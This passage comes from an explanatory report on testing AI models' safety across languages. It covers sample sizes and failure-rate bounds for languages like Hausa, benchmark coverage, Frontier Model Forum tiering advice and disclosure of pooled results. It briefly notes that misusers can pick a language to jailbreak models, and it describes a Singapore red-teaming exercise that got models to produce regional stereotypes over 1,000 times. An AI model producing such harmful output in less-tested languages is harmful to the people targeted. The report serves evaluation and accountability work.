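Finding the right conversations may be harder. If a language detector wrongly labels one in 10,000 of the other conversations as Hausa, about half of the conversations it labels as Hausa will be in other languages. A sample of 1,000 might then contain only about 500 Hausa conversations, and the upper bound on the failure rate after no failures would be 0.6% instead of 0.3%. Someone who reads Hausa should therefore check the sample and its automated labels.

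Current traffic also leaves out people who have stopped using the chatbot in Hausa. If the previous model answered badly, they may have switched to English or given up. When a new model handles Hausa well, they may return with different requests.

Traffic is an even poorer source of harmful requests. If 1% of Hausa conversations contain one, a tester needs about 30,000 Hausa conversations to find 299 harmful requests. A simple random sample of all traffic would need about 300 million conversations to include those 30,000. Having Hausa speakers write the requests is far more practical.

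### Shared benchmarks and tiers of coverage

Independent benchmarks let outsiders compare developers, but they mostly cover the same well-resourced languages. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is one of the best known. The Frontier Model Forum reported in July 2026 that it covered 12 areas of harm in English, French and Chinese, and that MLCommons planned to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. Even with those additions, AILuminate and Anthropic's seven-language test would together cover only ten languages, which do not include Swahili, Hausa or Yoruba.

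The Forum suggests that developers divide languages into tiers, because no one can test more than 7,000 of them in depth:

- **Full testing** for high-priority languages. Developers would choose these by number of speakers, the presence of people likely to cause harm, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources.
- **Basic testing** for additional languages.
- **A minimum safety floor** for low-resource languages, along with targeted research.

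For jailbreaks and other adversarial tests, the Frontier Model Forum recommends broader coverage, because a misuser can choose the language.

The Forum does not say how many prompts each tier needs, so meeting a tier doesn't yet guarantee anything about failure rates. A developer could test a low-resource language with 50 prompts and say that this testing meets the minimum floor. Even if the test found no failures, it would rule out only failure rates above 5.8%. A sensible tier system would specify a maximum acceptable failure rate as well as a level of effort.

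The Frontier Model Forum also advises developers to break results down by language, dialect or script, type of harm, method of eliciting responses, and disagreement between graders, rather than rely on a single aggregate score. Such a breakdown would have shown whether Anthropic's results were much worse in one of its seven languages than in the others.

Following this advice in full takes a lot of data. To test a 1% tolerance in each of Anthropic's 112 combinations of language and policy area, a developer would need at least 33,488 prompts, and twice as many to cover two methods of eliciting responses. With fewer prompts, the bounds for many combinations would be wide. Publishing the counts would still help, because readers could add them up by language or policy area and compute a bound for each.

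The Forum recommends testing a model separately from the finished product, because poor results in another language could come from the model, a safety classifier or both. Anthropic partly does this by reporting results with and without the claude.ai system prompt, which cut the overall failure rate to about an eleventh. But these figures combine all the languages, so readers can't tell whether the system prompt works equally well in each one, and neither figure includes the other safeguards. OpenAI's estimates from traffic cover only the model. To make a claim about a deployed product in Hausa, a developer would have to test the complete product in Hausa.

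Exercises that search for failures can prove that failures exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use. The Frontier Model Forum describes one that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority organised, in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to get models to produce stereotypes in regional languages. They succeeded more than 1,000 times and exposed cultural blind spots that a translated English test could easily miss. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of attempts, and the rate would describe only people who were trying hard to make the models fail.

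### Official commitments

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognised the need to improve AI systems' multilingual abilities and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultures. This encourages developers to test more languages, but a developer could describe a new Hausa test as progress whether it had 14 prompts or 1,400.

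Anthropic lists the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act among the rules its compliance framework covers. Even so, the company published only pooled rates for its seven-language test of harmful requests. An EU regulator could not tell from those rates whether Fable 5.1 is as safe in French as in English, although Anthropic tested both.
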